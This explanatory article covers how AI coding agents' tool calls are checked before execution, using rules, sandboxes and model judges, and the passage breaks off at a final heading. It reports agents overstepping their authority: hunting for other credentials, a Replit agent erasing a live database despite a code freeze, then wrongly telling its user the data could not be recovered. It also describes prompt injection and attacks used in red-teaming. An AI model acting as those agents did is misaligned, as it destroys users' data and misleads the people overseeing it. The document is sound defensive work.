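# Inspecting AI agents' tool calls for dangerous commands: observe mode, cut-offs and false positives

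## What is a tool call, and where can it be inspected?

Tool-call inspection means checking an AI agent's actions before they run. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, which are programs that read and write files, run shell commands, query databases or send data over a network. The model itself only produces text, including requests to use tools, known as tool calls, which other software carries out. A wrong call can delete a folder or publish a password, so a growing number of products check calls before running them. The need is clearest with coding agents, which commonly run on a developer's own machine with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has by default sent the tool calls of individual and team subscribers through an automatic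 check since 14 August 2026, where it used to ask the user to approve them.

### From request to execution

A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as the command text, file path, address or data the tool will act on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the application lists the available tools and the model picks one but never runs anything itself.

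Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out an old build before compiling a program again. The application sends the model this message along with the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call and stops. The application reads the name and the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back, after which the model either issues another call or writes its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call carries an identifier, the tool's name and an input object that holds the arguments. The developer's request might lead to this call, an example from Anthropic's *Hooks reference* in the form in which an inspecting program receives it:

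```json
{ "tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /tmp/build" } }
```

Bash is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. `rm` deletes, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts, and `/tmp/build` is a folder in the machine's temporary storage. The string describes the operation completely, but a reader can't tell from it whether anyone asked for the deletion.

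A tool call can be inspected after the model replies and before the application acts on the reply. Anthropic runs web searches and certain other tools on its own servers, and the application usually learns of these calls only after they have finished, too late to inspect them before they run.

### Hook, gateway and sandbox

A hook is a point where the agent's software runs a separate program before carrying out a tool call. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude Code pauses before the deletion above and passes the call to a short script. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf` and, on finding it, returns a denial with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script doesn't find the text, it returns nothing, and the call still goes through the ordinary permission checks because returning nothing does not count as approval. The example blocks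 a deletion that most developers would want to allow, a weakness of fixed command rules that the next section discusses. A hook also receives the working directory and the location of the session's transcript, so a more complex script could look up what the user had asked for.

A gateway is a separate process, outside the agent, that judges the calls hooks send to it. The networking company Cisco makes one called DefenseClaw. Cisco's *What is DefenseClaw?* explains that an inspector built into the agent has to be rebuilt for every agent, whereas one gateway can serve Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and others with a single policy file and a single audit log. Cisco's *OpenClaw Plugin*, the documentation for the connector to an agent called OpenClaw, describes a hook that sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and waits for the answer. A gateway therefore has little more information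 about any one call than the hook passes on, but it adds a record across all the agents that an organisation runs.

Both of these read a command before it starts but cannot follow it afterwards. A command can launch a second program, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the agent's software then has no view of that program or control over it. *Tool Approval*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a coding agent with a mode in which the model writes a script that calls the tools. The approval rules apply to the call that starts the script, but not to the calls the script makes.

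A sandbox closes this gap. It is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and networks a command can reach, and the limits apply to every process inside it, however that process started. But a sandbox's rules cover only paths and connections and take no account of the user's request. It will therefore block a write outside the project folder that the user wanted, and allow a command to delete every file inside the project when the user did not want that.

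Sources disagree about how much the other two checks add once a sandbox is in place. NVIDIA's security team holds that operating-system restrictions should make command-level blocks redundant, useful mainly as a backup if the sandbox is badly configured. But NVIDIA's advice concerns attacks, and it explicitly leaves inaccurate model output to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also objects that someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An agent that deploys software or administers a database needs such access, so the call's arguments are often the last thing anyone can check.

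### The four verdicts

A verdict is the inspector's decision on one call: allow, alert, ask a person, or block. An allowed call runs. An alert also lets the call run but leaves a warning for someone to review. If the verdict is to ask, the call is held until a person decides. A block stops the call, and the agent's software usually gives the model a reason so that it can try another way.

Products name these verdicts differently. Claude Code's hooks can allow, deny or escalate to the user, and Cisco's OpenClaw connector receives "allow", "block" or "warn". The ask verdict depends on what the agent's own interface supports. Cisco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* describes a gateway that scores an action, makes a high-severity finding and returns a pause, after which some agents can show the user their own prompt. For agents that can't, Cisco's *Approve risky tool calls before they fire* describes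 a substitute in which the agent receives a message that the call is blocked and awaiting approval, and an operator releases it from a separate screen. The UK AISI software can also decide to change a call's arguments before it executes or to end the whole run.

A verdict takes effect only if the inspector can enforce it. In observe mode, which vendors recommend for the first days or weeks, the inspector logs a block verdict but lets the call run.

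### Why an agent issues a dangerous call

Anthropic distinguishes four causes. The most common in its incident log is the overeager action, a step meant to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent hit an authentication error mid-task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

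An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong, for example when it treats a shared resource as a test copy or somebody else's branch of the code as its own. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague.

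In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output to divert the agent from the user's task, for example by telling it to send the project's secrets to an outside address. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release. It tuned its check to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

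The cause is seldom clear from the arguments. A command that sends secrets to an unknown address looks the same whether an attacker prompted it or the model came up with it, and Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. The causes do differ in how suspicious the call looks. Overeager actions are hard to catch because they resemble competent problem-solving and may be wrong only because nobody gave permission. Some inspectors therefore use a model judge, a second language model that reads the user's messages alongside the call.

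### Two incidents

On 8 December 2025 an anonymous Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac. The user had asked it to clean up an old code repository. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted the diagnosis that Claude gave after the event from the user's log, with the command in full:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is shell shorthand for the user's home directory. The most detailed account is Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, which lists documents, family photos and the machine's store of passwords among the losses. Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents, relies on one anonymous post for its account, and only guesses why the model added `~/`. An honest mistake seems the most likely of the four causes, but nobody has established that.

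Here the arguments alone would have been enough to identify the command as dangerous. A hook would have received `~/` unexpanded, so a rule would have had to recognise the symbol. A sandbox would have received the full path after the shell expanded it, and could have blocked the deletion because the path was outside the project. Neither check would have needed information about the user's intent, because cleaning up a repository never requires deleting a home directory.

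The other, harder incident involved Replit, an online platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying it out in July 2025 when the agent erased a live database (the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives the date as 18 July). Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and the instructions, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, were "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible.

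heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin's screenshots show the agent stating that it ran `npm run db:push`. An inspector would have found no path, database name or word for deletion in those arguments. `npm run` starts a script defined elsewhere in the project's files, and `db:push` is the script's label, which developers often use for a routine update of a database's structure. To recognize the danger, an inspector would have needed to know about the freeze and which database the script would reach. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. A sandbox would probably have let the command through too, because the application could not work without its database connection.

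The evidence for the exact command is weak because it comes from the agent's own account, and the same agent was wrong about the backup. Its claim to have "panicked" is also weak evidence of why it acted, since a model generated that text when someone asked it for reasons. Based on what happened, the agent seems to have taken an overeager action, and it may also have been mistaken about the database. In response, Replit separated the development database from the production one so that a command of this kind could no longer reach live data.

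### Counting the errors

Allowing either command would have been a false negative, which is a dangerous action that the inspector lets through. A false positive is a legitimate action that the inspector flags or blocks. The table sorts 10,000 tool calls by whether they were dangerous or legitimate and by what the inspector did. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Dangerous | Legitimate |
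|---|---|---|
| **Flagged or blocked** | 9 (caught) | 100 (false positives) |
| **Let through** | 1 (false negative) | 9,890 (rightly allowed) |

Each error rate is one cell divided by its column's total. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the inspector flags, here 100 of 9,990, or 1%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, here 1 in 10, or 10%. Recall is the share of dangerous actions it catches, here 90%. Anthropic reports its results as a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate.

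Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, here 9 of 109, or about 8%. An inspector with a false-positive rate of 1% can therefore be wrong in more than nine of every ten alarms. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is only 0.1% (10 in 10,000). If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous and the inspector had the same detection and false-positive rates, it would catch 90 and wrongly flag 99, and precision would rise to about 48%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the commands are harmful is therefore a very poor guide to precision on an ordinary working day.

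The false positive rate also depends on which calls are counted. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project run without review by its model judge, so the same number of wrongful blocks gives a higher rate when divided by the calls the judge examined than when divided by all the calls the agent made. The command text is also not always enough to classify a call as dangerous or legitimate. Anthropic's log includes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the shared server. If the user had named those branches, the same command would have been legitimate, and blocking it would have been a false positive.

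## How do fixed rules recognise a dangerous command?

A fixed rule is a written condition that software tests against each tool call, for example "block a forced delete of the home directory". It needs no language model, it runs in milliseconds, and it gives the same call the same verdict every time. Before any rule can match, though, the inspector has to turn a line of text into facts about what the command will do. Take these two commands:

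```
rm -rf ./build
rm -rf ~/
```

Two deletion commands can be identical except for their target. `./build` is a folder in the agent's current project, and the next compilation will recreate it. `~/` is the user's home directory, which was the target in the damaging incident of December 2025.

### From text to verdict

Suppose the user is called Ana and keeps the project in a folder named `shop`. An inspector might work through the two commands like this:

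| Step | Build folder | Home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | `rm -rf ./build` | `rm -rf ~/` |
| Parse the program and options | `rm`, recursive, forced | `rm`, recursive, forced |
| Resolve the target | `/home/ana/shop/build` | `/home/ana` |
| Match against rules | No match | Forced delete of a home directory |
| Assign a severity | None | Critical |
| Return a verdict | Allow | Block |

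Claude Code's shell tool puts the whole command in one field, so it is easy to extract. Other tools nest their arguments or put the program in one field and its options in another. A scanner for agent configuration files, documented by 777genius, therefore matches a forced delete of the root directory (the top of the file system) whether it appears as one string or in separate fields. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that collects all the text in a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If a call is too large to read in full, the firewall treats it as suspicious.

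The inspector then puts the command into a standard form, removing spelling differences that don't matter to the shell. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for shell commands that does this without running anything. The verifier keeps the original text alongside the rewritten version so that later rules can match either.

Parsing splits the command into program, options and targets according to the shell's own grammar. A rule can then test for the "recursive" and "forced" options however the agent wrote them. Parsing also helps to tell a deletion from the mention of one. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a set of 2,643 synthetic tool calls with deliberate look-alikes, including a dry run, a move to the trash and a deletion quoted inside a note. A plain search for `rm -rf` matches the quoted deletion as well as a real one. Parsers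 fail on some commands, and CARE blocks any command it can't parse that contains high-risk words.

The inspector needs the working directory and the user's home directory to resolve the target. CARE receives both, and it follows symbolic links, which are entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere.

Several rules may match the same call. AgentTrust, an open-source inspector that Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes, takes the highest severity among them. CARE adds up evidence instead. It gives each command four scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of program, the path, known dangerous patterns and the structure of the command, and combines them:

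score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

With the default settings, a command scoring below 0.15 runs and one scoring 0.35 or more is blocked. Anything in between is undecided. One of the published examples copies a build folder to another machine. It scores 0.40 for the program, because it transfers data over a network, 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines, and nothing for path or structure. The weighted total is 0.345, just below the limit for blocking. CARE passed the command to a model judge, which correctly allowed it. Liu and colleagues call the score a heuristic, not a probability. They tuned the weights and limits on 1,313 commands that they kept out of the test.

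### Why the target matters

A rule that checks only the program and its options can't distinguish the build folder from the home directory. SafeClaw's *How to Prevent AI Agents from Running rm -rf* recommends such a rule, which denies recursive deletion whatever the target. The rule protects Ana's home directory but also blocks the agent whenever it tries to delete an old build. Anthropic's example script, which searches for the text `rm -rf`, has the same defect.

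Other rule writers also check the target of the delete, but they disagree about which targets are critical. The open-source package guardrail ships its rule with two test cases. The rule must block a delete of the root directory and allow a delete of a folder inside the current one. Its pattern covers only the root directory, so a home directory needs a separate rule. shellfirm's *Protection Coverage* lists a rule for recursive deletes of the root directory, the current folder or everything in it. Splunk's *Detection*, written for ordinary Linux machines rather than agents, requires both the `-rf` options and one of four system directories.

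CARE scores the path and the kind of access together. Reading a file under `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, scores 0.10, and writing there scores 0.70. Any access to a stored private key scores at least 0.85, since reading a key may be enough to steal it. A delete inside the project or in temporary storage scores 0, but a destructive command aimed at `/`, `/etc` or `/usr` scores 1.00. After weighting, a score of 1.00 adds 0.30 to the total, twice the level at which CARE stops allowing a command. The published examples for these tiers include key files inside the home directory but not the home directory itself, so someone still has to decide which tier it belongs in.

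Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence contributed by removing one at a time. With all the fixed checks on, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands in their main test. That fell to 42.3% without the check on the kind of program, 52.7% without the path check, 60.9% without the known patterns, and 73.2% without the structural analysis. Removing the path check also lowered the false-positive rate slightly, from 1.8% to 1.5%. In this test, then, the path check helped catch more dangerous commands but did not reduce false positives, although one would expect it to from the build-folder example.

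### What product rules look like

Cisco's *Rule packs* lists 128 rules in the default set of DefenseClaw, the gateway introduced earlier. They fall into seven categories:

| Category | Rules | What they match | An example, with its severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `command` | 26 | Dangerous shell commands | Formatting a disk (critical) |
| `secret` | 22 | Passwords, keys and access tokens | A GitHub token (critical) |
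| `trust-exploit` | 21 | Phrases typical of prompt injection | A claim of authority in the arguments (high) |
| `c2` | 18 | Addresses associated with data theft or remote control | A fetch from Pastebin (medium) |
| `sensitive-path` | 17 | Files with credentials or system settings | The SSH key directory (high) |
| `enterprise-data` | 16 | Personal, medical and financial data | An email address (low) |
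| `cognitive-file` | 8 | Files that hold an agent's instructions or memory | `CLAUDE.md` (high) |

Only the `command` category, a fifth of the total, deals with shell commands themselves. Most of the others concern what a call contains or which file or address it touches. For example, a GitHub token in the arguments triggers a match regardless of whether the agent is about to print it, save it or post it to a website.

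The recursive-delete rule is critical, but its title limits it to a "critical root path", which suggests that the build folder would pass. The rule for running a command with administrator rights (`sudo`) is only low severity, presumably because so much ordinary work needs it. Each rule also has a confidence value. A private key is critical with a confidence of 0.98, while a UK NHS number is high severity with a confidence of 0.40. This difference makes sense because a private key usually has a distinctive header, while an NHS number is ten digits and looks like many other numbers.

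In Cisco's *Policies*, a rule is a short entry with a name, a text pattern and a severity. The severity determines the verdict, according to thresholds that the operator can change. Operators can also write exceptions, such as one that suppresses alerts for a particular test key and includes a reason and an expiry date. Another lets `git status` and similar commands that only display information run without the user's approval. If a pattern matches too much, Cisco's *Tuning* suggests tightening it, lowering its severity or removing it.

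Prempti works from the same idea with a different rule language. It is an experimental project built on Falco, an established tool that watches servers and containers for suspicious behaviour. CNCF, the cloud-computing foundation that hosts Falco, describes how a hook in Claude Code sends each tool call to Falco's rule engine, which answers with allow, deny or ask. A rule against deleting the home directory might look like this (an illustration in Prempti's format, not one of its own rules):

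```yaml
- macro: is_bash
  condition: tool.name = "Bash"

- rule: Deny home directory delete
  desc: Stops a forced recursive delete of the home directory
  condition: >
    is_bash
    and tool.input_command contains "rm -rf"
    and tool.input_command contains "~/"
  output: >
    Blocked a delete of the home directory (%tool.input_command)
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
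```

A macro gives a condition a name so that other rules can reuse it. A rule's `condition` tests fields of the tool call, its `output` is the message the agent receives, its `priority` is the severity, and its tag turns a match into a denial.

This rule blocks `rm -rf ~/` and allows `rm -rf ./build`. But it also blocks `rm -rf ~/shop/build`, the same build folder written as a path from the home directory, because that path also contains `~/`. An inspector that resolved the path before matching would avoid this false positive. Prempti gives its rules the working directory, and its default rules ask the user about file access outside the project. They also cover sensitive paths, attempts to switch off the agent's sandbox, known threats such as destructive commands, tampering with the agent's add-ons, and changes that would let an intruder stay on the machine.

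### Allowlists and denylists

A denylist lets every call run unless a rule forbids it, while an allowlist stops every call unless a rule permits it. Both can handle Ana's two commands correctly, but a denylist blocks the home-directory delete only if somebody thought to write a rule about home directories. An allowlist that permits deletes only inside the project blocks it even if nobody thought of home directories.

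Short denylists rarely flag harmless commands, but they miss most dangerous ones. Yang tested 50 hand-written patterns on 300 scenarios. They produced no false positives but missed 88.4% of the actions that should have been blocked. Liu and colleagues tested 22 patterns, which caught 17.3% of dangerous commands and flagged no harmless ones. Longer lists do much better, but they also allow unmatched calls by default. For example, if none of AgentTrust's 170 rules matches and its analyser finds no other warning sign, the call runs unless the operator has chosen to send such calls for review.

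Coding agents do such varied work that an allowlist short enough to check by hand would constantly interrupt them, while one long enough to avoid this may permit actions that a particular task doesn't need. *Sapien* (2026) proposes writing a new allowlist for each task. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and drafts the policy. The software then runs only what the policy permits and returns any denial to the agent instead of interrupting the user. For Ana's request to clear out an old build, such a policy could permit deletes only in `./build`. How well this method works depends on how well the model predicts what the task will require.

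Deny rules and allow rules also have to match differently. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, a deny rule matches if any part of the call is hazardous, but an allow rule matches only if the whole call falls within its scope. This is because one line of shell can contain several operations, and a harmless one doesn't make the others safe. Products often combine the two kinds of rule. Cisco's denylist, for example, has an exception for `git status`.

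### Three published tests

The table's counts for CARE and AgentTrust are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Dangerous actions missed | Legitimate actions flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0 of 48 | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 8.3 ms (median) |
| CARE | 53 of 220 (24.1%) | 3 of 329 (0.9%) | 2.3 ms (mean) |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 7 of 129 (5.4%) | 3 of 133 (2.3%) | 1.7 ms (median) |

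Each system was tested on a different test set, and these sets differ more than the systems do, so the results don't show that Aegis is the safest or CARE the least safe.

Yuan and colleagues chose their 48 attacks from documented techniques and ran them against 22 detection patterns. Eleven were attacks on databases through SQL, the language of database queries, eleven were prompt injections, and only eight were attacks through the shell. None of the patterns they list covers a recursive delete, so the perfect score doesn't show whether Aegis would protect Ana's home directory. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, catching them all would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, or about 31% for the eight shell attacks alone. The false positives are more informative. All six came from legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles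 a common attack, and an operator can write an exception for such queries.

CARE's test was harder and mostly came from public collections. The researchers kept all variants of a command in the same part of the data, so that CARE could not be tuned on one variant and tested on another. They compared CARE with nine competitors, two of which they had reconstructed from published designs. The researchers count 12 baselines because they include two versions of CARE and running no guard at all. The strongest rule-based competitor caught 57.3% of dangerous commands with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, caught 82.3%, more than CARE, but also flagged 45.9% of the harmless commands.

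CARE settles as many cases as it can without a language model. In the main test, its fixed checks left 117 of 549 commands undecided. It blocked 94 of these because the evidence was already strong enough, and sent the other 23 to a language model to judge. The model blocked 20 and released three, all of them legitimate copies between machines. This reduced the number of false positives from six to three, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

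Both error rates depend heavily on the commands in the test. CARE's false-positive rate rose from under 1% to between 8% and 13% when Liu and colleagues drew fresh harmless commands from a pool in which almost a third, such as a routine clean-up of temporary files, contained alarming words. They also had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's fixed checks cut that to 37.3%, but with the model judge switched on it was 52.5%, because the judge released commands that the fixed checks had stopped. The researchers suspect that the judge was lenient because the same model had written the attacks.

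Yang's hybrid of rules and a model judge had the opposite effect. On the 300 scenarios, adding a judge to AgentTrust cut the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. Much of the contrast comes from how the two systems use their judges. In CARE, the judge reviews commands that the fixed checks would otherwise block, so it can only release them. Yang's hybrid applies the more severe of the rules' and the judge's verdicts, which means that adding a judge can only make it stricter.

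AgentTrust's own scores need some care too. Yang wrote the rules and also labelled the 300 scenarios. He paired dangerous actions with harmless ones that look similar, such as deleting the root directory and deleting a project's folder of downloaded packages, so that keyword matching would fail. On those scenarios, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86 rules, then slipped to 97.0% when he almost doubled the rules to 170. By then the test had little room left to show an improvement. (The 97.0% includes the effect of four extra rules written for fictional addresses in the test; without them the 170 rules score 95.0%.)

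A second set of 630 scenarios was meant to be independent, but when one exposed a gap, Yang added a rule to close it and kept the scenario in the test. The resulting accuracy of 96.7% describes the repaired rules, as he says, and can't predict how they would do on new commands. Putting commands into standard form did help on this larger set, where the miss rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7% without that step. It made no difference on the 300 scenarios, because few of them contained disguised commands.

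Small, curated tests are good at showing that software handles known cases and at exposing gross errors. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of only 50 legitimate actions. The inspector's maximum-security setting blocked 18 of them, which was enough to show that it was unusable for ordinary work. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections, which looks quite different from the actions it was applied to. The fixed rules caused none. The default setting blocked none of the 50 actions, but an inspector that wrongly blocks one action in a hundred would often produce the same result. For an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, that error rate would mean several wrong blocks a day.

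The proportion of dangerous commands also affects how many blocks are mistakes. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. At the error rates from the main test, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. That share would be far larger at the higher false-positive rates from the other pool.

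### Harm that the text does not show

A shell offers many ways to write the same operation, and many programs can delete a file or send one elsewhere. Rule writers can cover only the forms they know or can reduce to a standard one. CARE has 139 patterns, a parser and a table of about 250 programs, and it still missed almost a quarter of the dangerous commands. It did worst on commands that reach outside the project, catching 62.5% of 80, and much better on credential theft, catching 92.1% of 38. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that determinism does not make a rule correct, because a wrong rule or a missing exception gives the wrong answer every time.

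Better patterns can't help when the harm depends on facts outside the command. `npm run db:push`, the command the Replit agent said it had run, is routine on a test database but disastrous on a live one. A path may contain a variable whose value is unknown until the command runs. The CyberSec Guru, a blog, gives an unverified account of an agent whose command to delete one folder became a command to delete the whole file system because a variable was empty. Other harm builds up over several calls. CARE checks each command in isolation and leaves such sequences out of scope. AgentTrust records the session and looks for seven dangerous sequences, but Yang's tests presented every scenario on its own, so they could not show whether this works.

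*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* uses the label "unknown" in its data, alongside "true" and "false", for cases where the call doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. An inspector can handle such a call by asking a person or looking for the missing fact.

Fixed rules can easily look up some facts. shellfirm's delete rule checks whether the target exists and reports the number and size of the files it holds. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) extends this idea to fixed checks that read a database before the agent changes it. In a simulated airline service, for example, a check confirms that a reservation is eligible for cancellation before the agent cancels it. These checks prevented a meaningful share of the cases in which the agent would have silently left the database in the wrong state. A similar check at Replit might have identified which database the script was about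 to change.

The code freeze would have been harder to look up, because Jason Lemkin had written it to the agent in ordinary English. To apply it, an inspector would have had to read the conversation and work out what he had permitted.

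## How does a model judge whether an action was authorised?

A fixed rule can establish that a command deletes something, but not that the user wanted it gone. That was the difficulty when a user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work, which may exist on a developer's own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the ones to remove, and issued a delete. For a single branch, with an invented name, the command would look like this:

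```
git push origin --delete old-login
```

`origin` is the usual name for the shared copy. The command is valid and developers run it every day, so a fixed rule would either block routine work or let this deletion through. Anthropic thinks an inspector should block the call because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

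Whether an action is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is authorised. Deleting a shared branch is dangerous no matter who asks, because the branch may contain other people's work, but it is authorised only if the user agreed to that deletion. An inspector that checked only for danger would stop an agent from deleting a branch even when the user had asked for that. If it checked only for authorisation, it would constantly interrupt the agent, because agents take many small steps, such as opening a file, that nobody explicitly asked for.

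Anthropic and OpenAI both use a model judge to decide whether an action was authorised. Anthropic's is part of auto mode, the automatic check that Claude Code now runs by default. OpenAI's is called Auto-review, and users have to switch it on in Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Which calls reach Anthropic's judge

The judge delays every call it examines, so auto mode sorts calls into three tiers and sends it only those that could do real harm. The first tier holds tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and any call the user's own permission rules already settle. The second holds edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo through version control. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project. An agent tidying up branches could therefore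 read the project's notes on branch names and edit a list of candidates without the judge, but the judge would examine the command that deletes the branches.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, adds some exceptions. Edits to certain files inside the project, such as Git's own records and Claude Code's settings, go to the judge because they can change what runs later or what the agent may do. Deletions of the home directory, the root directory and similar "critical paths" bypass the judge by default. A fixed check recognises them by their target, and in a terminal the user has two minutes to approve the command before Claude Code denies it. The check covers the target of the command that wiped a Mac in December 2025, although Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands.

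A user's allow rules apply before the judge, so a broad rule could let the most damaging commands run without the judge's review. Claude Code therefore sets some broad rules aside when a session enters auto mode, including those that allow any shell command, any command starting with `python`, or any script started through a package manager. Python will run whatever code the agent writes, so permission to run Python amounts to permission to do nearly anything. A standing rule allowing `npm run`, a package-manager command, would have let the Replit agent's `npm run db:push` run without a judge's review.

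Such rules are common. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with no sandbox and no approvals.

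Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply in auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that even these can let through a destructive option that the rule's writer didn't foresee. Users worried about this can send almost every shell command to the judge, but they then have to wait for a verdict each time.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in up to two stages. In the first, the model reads the session and the proposed call and gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the two prompts, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading. Anthropic added the slower second stage to avoid blocking legitimate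 calls. It cuts the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but also lets through a few additional dangerous actions.

Most of the prompt is fixed text on how to interpret the agent's actions and the user's consent. The judge has to evaluate what a command would do, however the agent has written it. If the agent saves a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents. If one line chains several commands, the whole line counts as one action. The judge has to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to go ahead.

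Users can edit the rest of the prompt, which describes in ordinary prose the systems they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the judge treats only the working folder and the servers configured for it when the session began as trusted.

The judge then checks its rules in a fixed order. The table shows how Anthropic's current order applies to the branch case and to an invented, unambiguous request.

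| Step | "Clean up old branches" | "Delete `old-login` on the shared server" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hard denial apply? | No | No |
| Does an ordinary block rule match? | Yes, irreversible loss of shared work | Yes, for the same reason |
| Does an exception cover it? | No | No |
| Did the user specifically ask for this action? | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Block | Allow |

Both columns show the same command and the same danger, and only the user's words differ. Typical exceptions are installing packages that the project already lists and sending a password to the service it belongs to. A hard denial ends the process at once, whatever the user has said.

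Anthropic asks for specific consent. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one.

A user can withhold consent in the same way. If someone tells the agent "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the judge blocks matching actions even where the default rules would allow them. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that its conditions have been met. Jason Lemkin gave Replit's agent this kind of instruction, a freeze on all changes. Because the freeze was that broad, a judge given his messages and the command would have had good grounds to block the command without knowing which database it would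 reach.

This protection is weaker than a written rule because Claude Code does not store the restrictions, and the judge has to find them in the conversation at every check. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Anthropic has also changed what it presumes users want. At launch, the default rules blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch. By late 2026, they allowed pushes to any branch of the repository in use, except branches whose names indicate that they are used for deployment, and the judge checked the contents of the push instead.

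### Supplying the missing facts

Even a clear record of what the user said may not be enough to judge an action. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last committed version and discards any changes made since, which could be a day's work. The text of the command doesn't show whether there are any changes to lose.

By August 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to check the state of the repository before such a command and pass the result to the judge. Claude Code now also checks where a push or a request to merge code would go, and passes on whether that destination is public, private or trusted, because sending a file to a public repository may be a leak even when sending it to the team's private one may be routine. New rules distinguish passwords and keys from confidential material and set out where each may go.

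Hard denials date from the same period. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The judge will therefore refuse some transfers that the user has plainly authorised, which Anthropic accepts for this one category. Organisations can add other hard denials.

Many of these changes followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context about the repository and the data in it. Under a later rule, the judge blocks an agent's attempt to delete a folder if the path is held in a variable and nothing the judge receives shows what the variable contains. The agent can then try again with the path written out in full.

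### How Auto-review works

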